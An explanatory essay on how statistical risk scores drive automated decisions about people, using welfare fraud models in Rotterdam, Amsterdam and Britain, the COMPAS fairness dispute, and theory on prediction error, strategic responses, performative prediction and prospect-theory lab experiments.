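# How predictable people are, and when automated decisions about them need human review

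## How a prediction becomes a decision about a person

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computed output settles or largely settles. Courts use such outputs to decide whether to release or detain people before trial, lenders use them to accept or refuse applicants, and benefit agencies use them to choose which claims to investigate. Employers and insurers use them too. Most of these decisions rely on a risk score, a number that estimates how likely a person is to do something or to have something happen to them. The score comes from a statistical model, which can be a checklist with points or several hundred decision trees added together. Either kind of model is built from past records of other people and what happened to them.

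Some organisations let the score determine the outcome automatically. Others use human review, in which a person examines the individual case and has the power to change the outcome. An override is a decision by the reviewer that departs from the algorithm's recommendation.

### From old files to an interview

The Dutch city of Rotterdam used a risk score between 2017 and 2021 to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and its source code from the city. It also found the training data in the code of a file that officials had sent without realising the data was there, so this system is more open to inspection than most of its kind.

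The city trained the model on the files of people it had already investigated, because it knew the answer only for them. How those people had been picked, by suspicion or by rota, therefore determined what the model could learn from. Staff then assembled 315 facts about each person, including age, gender, neighbourhood, marital status, language skills and caseworkers' own remarks, some of them about physical appearance. Rotterdam wrote in its entry for the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, that the algorithm did not process age, but the journalists found age among the inputs.

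Next the city needed an outcome to predict. A benefit agency cares about money going to people who aren't entitled to it, and perhaps about dishonesty in particular, but its database records only what officials concluded. Rotterdam's files were labeled "yes fraud" or "no fraud", and "yes fraud" included unintentional breaches, so someone who misread a form got the same label as someone who hid a salary.

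A label like that can depend heavily on judgement, as British benefit statistics show. In *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions sorts overpayments into fraud, claimant error and official error. The same missing information and the same sum of money can count as fraud or claimant error, depending on whether an official suspects intent. The line between claimant error and official error is also disputed. In its *Report on Accounts* (2026), the National Audit Office, the state auditor, repeats an objection dating back to 2018-19 that the department blames claimants for failing to declare income from other benefits, even where its own records show that income. These overpayments came to an estimated £62 million in 2025-26. A model fitted to the auditor's labels would predict something different from one fitted to the department's.

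Agencies often predict an outcome they have data on instead of the one they care about. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives the example of police forces using arrests to stand in for crimes, though officers miss many crimes and choose whom to arrest for the ones they see. An American healthcare system wanted to find the patients who would gain most from extra care, but its algorithm predicted healthcare costs. It therefore underestimated the needs of Black patients, who had cost less than equally ill patients of other races. Amsterdam's model for new welfare applications instead predicted whether an application was "investigation worthy", a label the city conceded was open to subjective interpretation, according to a later inquiry by Lighthouse Reports. Such a model predicts what an official would think of a file,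 which may not match what the applicant did.

Once the files and labels are ready, software fits the model to them. Rotterdam's model consisted of 500 decision trees. A tree is a chain of up to nine questions about a person's record, such as "Is your gender female?", and each path through the questions ends in a value. The software builds each new tree to correct errors left by the earlier ones. To score a person, it adds up the values from all the trees and rescales the total to a number between 0 and 1.

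A score affects a decision only once someone sets a threshold, the score at which the decision changes. Rotterdam ranked its recipients by score and investigated those at the top. It chose how many to investigate each year, about 1,000 on average. A recipient could therefore be investigated one year and not the next with the same score, because the city had changed that number or because other people's scores had changed. Amsterdam instead used a fixed threshold of 0.56.

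The next step is to act on the score. Rotterdam's letter invited the recipient to an interview, after which an income consultant decided whether the benefit was lawful. Some people only had to hand over bank statements. Others received home visits from investigators who reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes, and small errors could lead to cuts or large repayment demands. The city could have responded to the same score more mildly, for example by phoning to offer help with the paperwork. People chose the files, the facts, the outcome, the cut-off and the consequence, while software fitted the model and scored and ranked the recipients. People would have had to make those choices even if a computer had stopped the payments by itself.

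### Where a person can stand in the process

Under full automation, software applies the rule and the outcome takes effect without anyone examining the case. This doesn't have to involve prediction. An employer's program that rejects every applicant without a required qualification only carries out a rule that people wrote by hand. Such a program can't take account of facts that nobody planned for. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes an assessor who recorded that an amputee had no foot problems while filling in a computerised form that determined eligibility for a state-funded caregiver.

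When a system advises an official, a person reviews the case before the decision. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes, can ask for an advance before their first payment. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a model scores these requests and refers the high-risk ones to an employee, who approves or declines them. The employee sees no score and does not know that the referral came from a model. As a further guard against automatic suspicion, the department also refers a random selection of low-risk requests. The department says a human always decides, but this is true only of referred requests. Requests that no fraud control picks out are approved automatically, usually on the same day. Only an employee can refuse an advance, which is sensible if a wrongful refusal is the error that hurts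 claimants most.

When review happens on appeal, a person reviews the decision only after it has been made, and only if the claimant objects. Someone refused an advance can use the ordinary appeal route, since the Department for Work and Pensions has no separate route for cases the model refers. An appeal can correct an official's wrong decision, but it doesn't help claimants who give up or never learn that they could have challenged the refusal.

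Staff who supervise the system as a whole review results in bulk and can adjust the model, change the threshold or switch the system off, but they do not reopen individual decisions. In its check on 2024-25, the British department found that claimants aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely as those aged 35 to 44 to have a request referred, yet officials refused the older group's referred requests only 58% as often. An employee reviewing referrals one at a time, without scores or totals, could hardly have noticed this pattern. The department decided to retrain the model.

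Whether a system counts as making automated decisions depends on which decision is meant. In October 2026 a member of parliament asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation. The minister replied, in the UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". Because it specifies "directly" and "claims", this answer may not cover indirect referrals or requests for advances, which are separate from the claims behind them. The same year, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported a trial of a model that helps to pick claims for review, with staff still making every decision about payment. The model's score does not end anyone's benefit, but it helps to determine who must go through a review, and that is already a decision that burdens the person concerned. Legal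 definitions of an automated decision differ on where to draw the line.

### Counting the mistakes

To judge a score, one first needs the base rate, the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome occurs. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions estimates base rates of overpayment by having specialists check a sample of claims. In the latest figures, it had overpaid 2 in 100 State Pension claims, 21 in 100 Universal Credit claims and 33 in 100 claims for Pension Credit, a top-up for poorer pensioners.

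Suppose 200 of an agency's 10,000 claimants commit fraud. The agency's model flags 80% of the fraudsters and 10% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed fraud | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Did not | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome who are missed, here 40 of 200, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome who are wrongly flagged, here 980 of 9,800, or 10%. Even with these error rates, precision, the share of flagged people who have the outcome, is only 160 of 1,140, or 14%, so an investigator who checks every flagged case will find about six honest claimants for every fraudster.

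Precision is low because honest people outnumber fraudsters 49 to 1, not because the model is especially bad. Even a small share of the honest group outnumbers most of the fraudsters. With the same two error rates and a base rate of 20%, the model would flag 1,600 fraudsters and 800 honest claimants, and precision would rise to 67%. This problem is not visible in overall accuracy. The model in the table classifies 89.8% of people correctly, but a rule that flags nobody would be 98% accurate without catching any fraudsters.

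Raising the threshold would reduce the 980 and increase the 40. Those 40 also matter for review, because investigators never see them unless somebody looks for them. This is a second reason for the British practice of sending randomly chosen low-risk requests to staff.

Agencies tend to report how much better a model does than random selection, but a claimant would want to know its precision, the share of flagged people who have actually done something wrong. The British department puts its advances model at 2.9 times as effective as a random sample, and Rotterdam's internal evaluation found its own model 50% better than picking people at random. Neither figure gives the precision, which also depends on the base rate. A model that triples a base rate of 1% is still wrong about 97 of every 100 people it flags, while one that triples a base rate of 20% is right about 60. For advances, the base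 rate is itself uncertain. Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, told MPs in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that it had no formal programme of random checks to measure the exact share of fraudulent requests, and inferred the level from wider statistics. The department also counts a referral as correct when an official refuses the advance, so any error by the official affects the model's measured effectiveness.

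Comparing a programme's results with the base rate can also show that its targeting adds little. Research by the Administrative Fairness Lab, as reported by IBTimes UK, found that 21% of the department's Targeted Case Reviews identify a payment error. Those reviews are meant for claims at risk of being wrong, yet the specialists found overpayments at the same rate in their sample of Universal Credit claims. The two counts may define an error differently, but they give little evidence that the targeting works.

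Precision and the false positive rate describe what happens at one threshold, while calibration describes the scores themselves. A model is calibrated if, of people given a 30% risk, about 30% have the outcome. If 100 claimants each score 0.3 and 60 of them have wrong payments, the scores are too low. The scores from Amsterdam's model were too high. More than half of its training files were labelled "investigation worthy", while the city's old manual process had flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. When the city tried the model on real applications in the summer of 2023, it flagged too many people, and the city shelved it that November. A model can also be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to tell people apart, as when it gives each of the 10,000 claimants a 2% risk and 2% of them have wrong payments.

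AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a model's scores separate people with an outcome from people without it. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Suppose two fraudsters score 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest claimants score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The fraudster scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. The curve plots the share of true cases caught against the share of other people wrongly flagged as the threshold moves, and guessing gives a straight diagonal. The curve for Rotterdam's model rose so little above the diagonal that Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist whom Lighthouse Reports consulted, called the model "essentially random guessing".

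AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it can be misleading. If the model in the table gives only two scores, flagged and not flagged, its AUC is 0.85, which most people would call good, but its precision is 14%.

The usual measure for predictions of amounts, such as next year's income, is R², the share of squared error removed compared with guessing the average for everyone. An R² of 0 means the predictions are no better than that guess, and 1 means they are perfect. Because R² is based on squared error, it makes the improvement in the typical error look larger than it is. If incomes in a group typically differ from the group's average by £10,000, an R² of 0.2 leaves 80% of the squared error. The square root of 0.8 is about 0.894, so the typical error falls to about £8,940, only 11% less than before. Halving the typical error would take an R² of 0.75.

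### A group's average and one of its members

*When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a car insurer that charges an applicant more for owning a bright red sports car, because such cars have more accidents than others. The applicant, a highly skilled driver, objects. The insurer may be right about the accident rate for red sports cars but still overestimate this driver's risk, because it has measured only how often people with similar cars have accidents.

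The same holds for the 1,140 flagged claimants. If each has a 14% chance of having committed fraud, and the cases are independent, the number who committed fraud in the next batch of that size will nearly always fall between about 135 and 185. That forecast is useful for budgeting for investigators, but it is almost no help in deciding whether a particular claimant committed fraud. Larger batches make the forecast of the total proportionally more precise, but they don't reduce the uncertainty about each person.

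More detail helps up to a point. If the insurer added the driver's record and annual mileage, the comparison group would resemble the applicant more closely, but it would also be smaller, so the insurer would have fewer past drivers from whom to estimate the accident rate. Some error, which statisticians call irreducible error, may remain however good the model is, because the recorded information does not determine who will have an accident.

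A reviewer might know something that the record leaves out, as anyone who had met the amputee would have. To be useful, a reviewer of the 1,140 flagged claimants has to clear most of the 980 honest ones and still recognise most of the 160 fraudsters. Accepting every flag changes nothing, and clearing files at random lets both groups go in equal proportion. An agency that wants to act on a score therefore needs to find out how good the predictions are and whether a reviewer improves the decisions.

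## Mathematical limits on accuracy and fairness

Some limits on risk scores follow from arithmetic alone, so they apply to any model. They concern how accurate a prediction can be, what happens once people respond to it, and how its errors are distributed across groups.

### Errors that better models can and cannot remove

Suppose that 1,000 benefit claimants have identical records and that 300 of them receive the wrong amount. A model has to give all 1,000 the same prediction. If a wrong payment counts as 1 and a correct one as 0, the best prediction is 0.3, which has an average squared error of 0.21. A model that predicts 0.5 has an error of 0.25, and the extra 0.04 is the square of the distance between 0.5 and 0.3.

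The same sum works for any collection of records. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, write it like this:

expected squared error = E[(Y − m(X))²] + E[(m(X) − f(X))²]

X is a person's record, Y is the outcome, f(X) is the model's prediction, m(X) is the average outcome among everyone with the same record, and E is an average over the population. Irreducible error, E[(Y − m(X))²], measures how much outcomes differ among people with the same record. Learning error, E[(m(X) − f(X))²], measures how far the model's predictions are from the average outcomes for each record. The two add up to the model's mean squared error, E[(Y − f(X))²], because the deviations of outcomes above and below m(X) cancel out among people with the same record.

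Learning error comes from models that are too simple and from limited data. If the risk of a wrong payment rises with age up to 50 and then falls, a straight line will misstate it, even if fitted to ten million files. If the true risk for claimants with a given record is 30%, an agency with only 20 such past claimants will typically misestimate it by about 10 percentage points, and an agency with 2,000 by about one. A more flexible model reduces the first kind of error but increases the second, because it has more to estimate from the same files.

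| Change | Irreducible error | Error from too simple a model | Error from limited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of more people | No effect | No effect | Falls |
| A more flexible model | No effect | Falls | Usually rises |
| More facts about each person | Falls if the facts bear on the outcome | May change | Usually rises |
| An outcome nearer in time | Usually falls | May change | May change |

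More files and better algorithms therefore reduce only learning error. An agency can lower the irreducible error only by changing the task, either by recording new information or by predicting a different outcome. Behavioural economists estimate the irreducible error in laboratory experiments. They use the term "completeness" for the share of the possible reduction in error that a model achieves.

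The minimum error doesn't depend on who or what makes the prediction. Lundberg and colleagues apply their equation to human experts as well as software. A reviewer who reads the same fields as the model can correct its learning error, but can do better than m(X) only by finding out something the record leaves out.

Some irreducible error comes from events that nobody could have known about when the data were collected. Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 families from a long-running American study in which researchers had tried to predict children's school grades at 15 from data collected up to age 9. For a boy they call Charles, the best model predicted an average of 3.15 out of 4, and he reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he had started working in the basement instead of the family dining room and played video games there. His mother found out, and his grades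 recovered. A survey at age 9 could not have recorded this. Other irreducible error comes from facts that researchers could have recorded but didn't, or recorded too coarsely.

In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2024) object to calling prediction error "irreducible" unless it comes from pure chance. An outcome that is hard to predict from today's surveys may be easy to predict from tomorrow's data, and they argue that nobody can know when all the avoidable error has gone. This is a fair warning against calling people unpredictable from one dataset. But an agency that must decide a claim this week has only the record it holds, and that record limits how accurate its prediction can be.

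Yan and Rahal add a source of error that the equation above does not show, mismeasurement of the outcome itself. Rotterdam's "yes fraud" label, for example, covered honest mistakes. Training a model on more files labelled this way would have made it better at predicting the label and lowered its measured error, but it would not have made the model any better at finding dishonest people.

### When people respond to the score

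The equation assumes that records and outcomes stay as they are when an agency starts to use a score. People who know or guess how a score works may instead change their records to improve it. Researchers call the study of this problem strategic classification. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, set out its standard model, which dates from 2016, as a game with two moves. The decision-maker announces a rule f that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1). Each applicant then changes their record from x to the x′ that gives the highest value of

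f(x′) − λc(x, x′)

where c is the cost of the change and λ is the weight that applicants give to cost. Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so a rejected applicant pays for the change whenever λc is below 2.

Suppose a lender wants to accept everyone with a credit score of 600 or more. Applicants can raise their scores by up to 40 points with effort they find worthwhile, for instance by moving debts between accounts, without becoming more likely to repay. With a threshold of 600, everyone who starts at 560 or above gets a loan. If the lender raises the threshold to 640, only those who start at 600 or above can reach it, which restores the lender's original accuracy. But creditworthy applicants who start between 600 and 639 now have to manipulate their scores to get loans they already deserved.

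The correction works only if people manipulate their scores as much as the lender expects. An applicant at 610 who does nothing is now refused, which Lv and colleagues call over-defence. If applicants raise their scores by 60 points, more than the lender expected, people who start at 580 are approved, which is under-defence.

To predict which will happen, Lv and colleagues replace the rational applicant with one who follows prospect theory, the best-known account in behavioural economics of how people choose under risk. These applicants feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, 2.25 times as strongly in the main tests. They have only a rough idea of where they stand when they judge their chances, and they overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. On one setting of the formula, they weigh a 5% chance of acceptance as if it were about 13%, and an 80% chance as if it were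 about 60%.

On a set of German credit records, a classifier trained against rational applicants was 74.3% accurate when applicants behaved rationally and 68.2% accurate when they had prospect-theory biases. The prospect-theory classifier reached 79.4% with biased applicants. On census data with rational applicants, however, it scored 75.3%, against 78.5% for the standard approach. Lv and colleagues simulated the applicants' responses using the kinds of bias built into their own classifier. The results therefore show how much accuracy a lender can lose by making a wrong assumption about applicants, but not how real applicants behave.

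### When the decision changes the outcome

A decision based on a score can also change the outcome, even if nobody tries to manipulate anything. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that judges an applicant likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Predictions that influence their own outcomes are called performative. They can also make themselves wrong, as when a traffic service predicts a clear road and drivers fill it.

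Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a biased coin, which can be restated in terms of loans. Suppose that 60% of one type of applicant would default if the bank had no scores. For every point the bank's prediction is above 50%, its harsher terms raise the true default rate by 0.2 points. The bank trains a model on old data, predicts 60%, and finds that 62% default. It retrains, predicts 62%, and finds that 62.4% default. The gap between prediction and outcome shrinks by four-fifths each time, and both converge to 62.5%.

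Perdomo and colleagues call a model at this point performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it helped produce gives the same model. The bank's records would show a perfectly calibrated score, but not that the score itself caused 2.5 points of the defaults.

A stable model isn't necessarily the most accurate one. If the bank predicted a 66.7% default rate, about 63.3% of these applicants would default. The prediction would be too high, but its average squared error would be slightly lower than the stable model's, because outcomes are easier to predict when the default rate is further from 50%. The review *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning, or fitting people as they are, from steering, or moving them to where they are easier to predict. An institution rewarded only for accuracy has a reason to do both.

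The bank's figures settled because borrowers responded only mildly to its predictions. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the population's response is weak enough and the measure of error is suitably smooth and curved. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Thresholds are a common reason for the conditions to fail, because a tiny change in someone's score can change how they are treated.

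Publishing a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this made accurate economic forecasts impossible. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that a forecast can still come true after publication if the outcome varies continuously with it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves, without requiring continuity, that an algorithm can always find predictions that remain calibrated despite their own influence, though it sometimes has to choose at random between two forecasts.

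The same paper shows that calibration may be worth little when a forecast affects the outcome. In its example, an event's probability is always one point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it when the forecast is higher. No forecast can therefore equal the event's actual probability. A forecaster who picks at random between 50% and slightly over 50% is right on average and almost perfectly calibrated, but has an R² of zero. Always forecasting 0% would make the event happen only 1% of the time, so that forecast would be correct 99% of the time.

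An agency therefore can't tell from a good calibration record whether its score predicted what people would have done anyway or influenced what they did. Acting on a prediction can also make it look wrong. If a school's counsellors give extra help to students with a high predicted risk of dropping out, and the help works, fewer of them will drop out than predicted. The most direct way to measure these effects is to randomly assign people with the same score to different treatment and compare what happens to them.

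### Equally accurate models that flag different people

Even if an agency has good data and nobody responds to its score, it may have no single best model. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) gives an example with 100 people and two yes-or-no facts about each. Each of the four combinations of facts describes 25 people. The 50 people with exactly one of the facts have the outcome, and the other 50 do not. A linear rule, which adds up points and compares the total with a threshold, can't reproduce this pattern. The best linear rules get three of the four combinations right. There are four such rules, and each is 75% accurate and misclassifies a different 25 people. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, and nobody gets the same result under all four.

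The share of people on whom two models disagree can't exceed the sum of the models' error rates, because when two yes-or-no predictions about a person conflict, one of them must be wrong. Two models that are wrong about 30% and 31% of people can disagree about up to 61% of them, while two models that are each wrong about 2% can disagree about at most 4%.

Marx and colleagues also fitted their own linear models to real data on defendants in Florida, which the news organization ProPublica had published for its investigation of COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. One model that was 1% less accurate than the best gave a different prediction for over 17% of the defendants. For 44%, the prediction depended on which of the nearly equivalent models one chose. These figures are worst cases because the software searched for the models that disagreed most. Routine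 retraining would probably change fewer predictions.

An agency rarely makes this choice knowingly. According to *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025), rival models arise from different decisions during development, noise in the data, and even the random numbers used to start training. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier findings that rival models' predictions vary most for people near the threshold and that this variation disproportionately affects minority groups.

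The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* follows Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman in distinguishing two meanings of "arbitrary". A decision can be arbitrary because officials apply a rule inconsistently, or because there is no good reason for the rule, as when a coach picks a track team by the colour of the runners' shoes. An agency that always uses the same model is consistent, and it can justify using a model of that accuracy. But it can't give a refused applicant a reason for using this model instead of an equally accurate one that would have accepted them.

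Multiplicity can also be useful. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) calls it potentially harmful in medical and legal decisions but not inherently bad. If many models are equally accurate, an agency can choose one that is easier to explain or has a smaller gap in error rates between groups.

Disagreement among models can also show which cases a person should review. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, averaged the predictions of several equally good models and deferred a case to a person if the average was close to the threshold or if small changes to the input moved the predictions a lot. Compared with checking a single model, this left far fewer wrong predictions unreviewed and moderately increased the number of cases deferred.

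Their calculations assume that the reviewer always gets the answer right. They also warn that models can all agree and still be wrong. Models trained on the same files share the gaps in those files. For example, all of them would have confidently predicted that the amputee whose form recorded no foot problems had no trouble with their feet.

### The dispute over COMPAS

The argument about how errors should fall on different groups became famous in 2016, when ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS, which scores defendants from 1 to 10. ProPublica compared the scores that defendants in Broward County, Florida, received in 2013 and 2014 with who reoffended in the following two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, black defendants were about half as likely to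 have a low-risk score. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against black people.

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that the score's precision was about the same for black and white defendants. Researchers led by Anthony Flores found that the score was calibrated across races, meaning that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, re-examined the records of 6,150 defendants and found that both sides had their facts right. At every cut-off from 4 upwards, precision was about equal for black and white defendants, but error rates differed. Some critics had said that ProPublica's cut-off of 4 was too low, but the gap in error rates remained when the cut-off was 7. Chouldechova then proved that the gap had to exist, because a score can't have both equal precision and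 equal error rates when groups reoffend at different rates. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

The proof takes a few lines. Let p be a group's base rate, FPR its false positive rate and FNR its false negative rate. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the score correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − precision)/precision wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of people wrongly flagged. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

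FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 50% and 30%, and the score has a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

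A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the score misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet people who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged in Group A as in Group B. In Broward County, the difference in base rates would have made the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times that for white defendants, even if precision and false negative rates had been equal. The false negative rate was actually lower for black defendants, which widened the gap.

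An agency can remove one inequality only by creating another. To bring Group A's false positive rate down to 17% at the same precision, the score would have to miss 74% of the group's reoffenders, up from 40%. The agency could instead give Group B the same error rates as Group A, but then only 39% of the flags in Group B would be correct. Chouldechova suggests that unequal precision may sometimes be better, and that an agency can get it by using a different cut-off for each group. Anyone who tries to build a fair model, as Amsterdam did for welfare applications, has to make some choice of this kind.

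In 2016, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a companion theorem that applies to scores without a cut-off. It concerns three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

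Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its members without the outcome, and y the average score of those with it. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p). With a base rate of 50%, x has to equal 1 − y, and with a base rate of 30%, it has to be three-sevenths of 1 − y. Two groups with these base rates can have the same x and y only if x is 0 and y is 1, which means that the score is never wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can roughly meet all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect.

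### Which inequality matters, and whether the base rates are real

The theorems don't settle who was right about COMPAS, because the two sides were concerned with different people. A judge who reads a high score wants it to mean the same thing whoever the defendant is, while a defendant who would not have reoffended cares about the chance of being wrongly flagged. Chouldechova calculates how unequal false positive rates could affect sentences. If flagged defendants get the longest sentence in a range and everyone else gets the shortest, then among people who would not reoffend, the difference in average sentence between the groups is the length of the range multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With a range of six months and the rates in the table, people in Group A who would not reoffend would serve about six weeks more on average than those in Group B.

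The opposing argument is that unequal error rates can appear even if a score gives everyone's exact risk. Suppose each person's true risk of reoffending is either 60% or 20%, and the score reports it correctly without using group membership. Three-quarters of Group A and one-quarter of Group B have the higher risk, so the base rates are again 50% and 30%. If a court flags everyone with a 60% risk, the false positive rate is 60% in Group A and 14% in Group B. This gap appears even though every score is correct, so a gap in false positive rates can't by itself prove that a score is biased.

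Calibration doesn't prove fairness either, because a calibrated score may still fail to tell people apart. If a lender gave everyone in Group A the group's average risk of 50% as their score, and refused them all, it would turn away the quarter of the group whose risk is only 20%. Meeting either criterion doesn't guarantee that the score uses the information that separates one person from another, so that has to be checked separately.

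Both arguments also rely on recorded base rates, which may be wrong. COMPAS data record who came to the attention of the police again, not who committed another crime. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so many offenders never appear in the data. If police catch offenders at different rates in different groups, a fairness test based on those records may be misleading.

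The error could be large. Suppose that 60% of people in both groups actually reoffend, but police catch five-sixths of the reoffenders in Group A and half of those in Group B. The recorded base rates would be 50% and 30%, as in the table, and the score would flag 500 people in Group A and 300 in Group B even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. Equal precision would then be evidence of unequal treatment. The records alone can't show whether this has happened. A benefit agency can partly protect itself by having specialists check a random sample of claims, as the British department does for overpayments. A court has no comparable way to find out which defendants committed undetected crimes.

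Narayanan (2025), a computer scientist and co-author of the textbook on fairness cited above, argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the debate over such criteria has taken attention away from more important questions. Narayanan asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. People can object to detaining someone for a crime not yet committed, whatever the error rate. In a survey Narayanan describes, Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that detention is justified only if a defendant poses an extremely high risk of serious crime, and that no existing tool could identify such people.

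Narayanan also gives the example of hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of no vendor that has let outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. Journalists found that one video-interview tool scored the same video much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool that scored applicants at random would have equal error rates in every group, so it could pass an audit that checked only error rates.

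Narayanan credits public scrutiny of bias with real changes, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a CV screener that disadvantaged women. He supports using fairness metrics as diagnostics that may reveal a problem in the wider system, but objects to using them as constraints that a model must satisfy. This criticism leaves the theorems intact, because any agency that uses a score still has to choose a threshold and accept the resulting errors. But it implies that an agency should first ask whether it ought to make the decision by prediction at all, and whether the score predicts anything useful, since equal error rates can't make up for a bad answer to either question.

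Narayanan also blames much of the harm from automated decisions on the lack of explanations and appeals. Developers and agencies resist providing them because they require staff, and a major reason to automate is to save on staff. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have observed that some vendors sell a product as fully automatic and then, when errors appear, point to fine print requiring a human to always make the final decision.

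## Laboratory tests of models of human choice

Measuring how well a model predicts people is easier in a laboratory than in a court or a benefit office. An experimenter can give hundreds of people the same choice, pay them according to what they choose and record their answers immediately. Because many people face identical conditions, the experimenter can also estimate the irreducible error, which an agency can seldom do when every case is different. Much of this research uses lotteries with stated prizes and probabilities, and many of the models it tests come from economics and psychology.

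### From expected value to prospect theory

The expected value of a lottery is the average payment over many plays. A ticket with a 5% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing has an expected value of 0.05 × $100, or $5. If people cared only about expected value, they would swap the ticket for any sure payment above $5 and refuse anything less. Economists use the term "certainty equivalent" for the sure payment that a person finds just as good as the lottery.

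Expected utility theory allows for the fact that a second $100 usually matters less to people than the first. It replaces each amount of money x with its utility u(x) and averages the utilities, using the probabilities p as weights:

U = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

Suppose u(x) = x^0.88. The $100 prize then has a utility of 57.5, and a 5% chance of winning it has a utility of 2.88, the same as about $3.30 in cash. Someone with this utility curve would sell the ticket for less than its expected value. Expected utility with a curve of this shape can therefore explain why people pay to avoid risk, but not why many of the same people buy lottery tickets.

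The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed an explanation, cumulative prospect theory, in 1992. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss compared with a reference point, such as what they have now:

v(x) = x^α for a gain

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for a loss

People also treat a probability p as if it were a different number, the decision weight w(p):

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

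If α and β are below 1, each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. If λ is above 1, losses matter more than equal gains. If γ is below 1, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates for their participants were 0.88 for α and β, 2.25 for λ, and 0.61 for γ with gains and 0.69 with losses.

For the $100 ticket, these medians give 0.05^0.61 = 0.161 and 0.95^0.61 = 0.969. The two add up to 1.130, and raising that to the power 1/0.61 gives 1.222. The decision weight is 0.161/1.222, or 0.132, so a 5% chance counts as if it were 13%. Multiplying the weight by 57.5 gives 7.57, which is the value of about $10 in cash, so a person with the median parameters would value the ticket at about twice its expected value.

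The same person would accept about $77 for a 95% chance of $100, which is $18 less than its expected value. They would pay about $8 to avoid a 5% risk of losing $100. Prospect theory can therefore explain why one person buys both lottery tickets and insurance.

### How much of the predictable behaviour a theory captures

The usual way to test such a formula is to fit it to some people's answers and measure its errors on others. On its own, the size of the error doesn't show whether a better formula exists. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, therefore compare each model with the best possible one:

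completeness = (E_naive − E_model) / (E_naive − E_irreducible)

E_naive is the error of a simple guess, E_model is the error of the model, and E_irreducible is the error that no model could remove using the same information. A model with a completeness of 0 is no better than the simple guess, and one with a completeness of 1 is as accurate as any model could be with that information.

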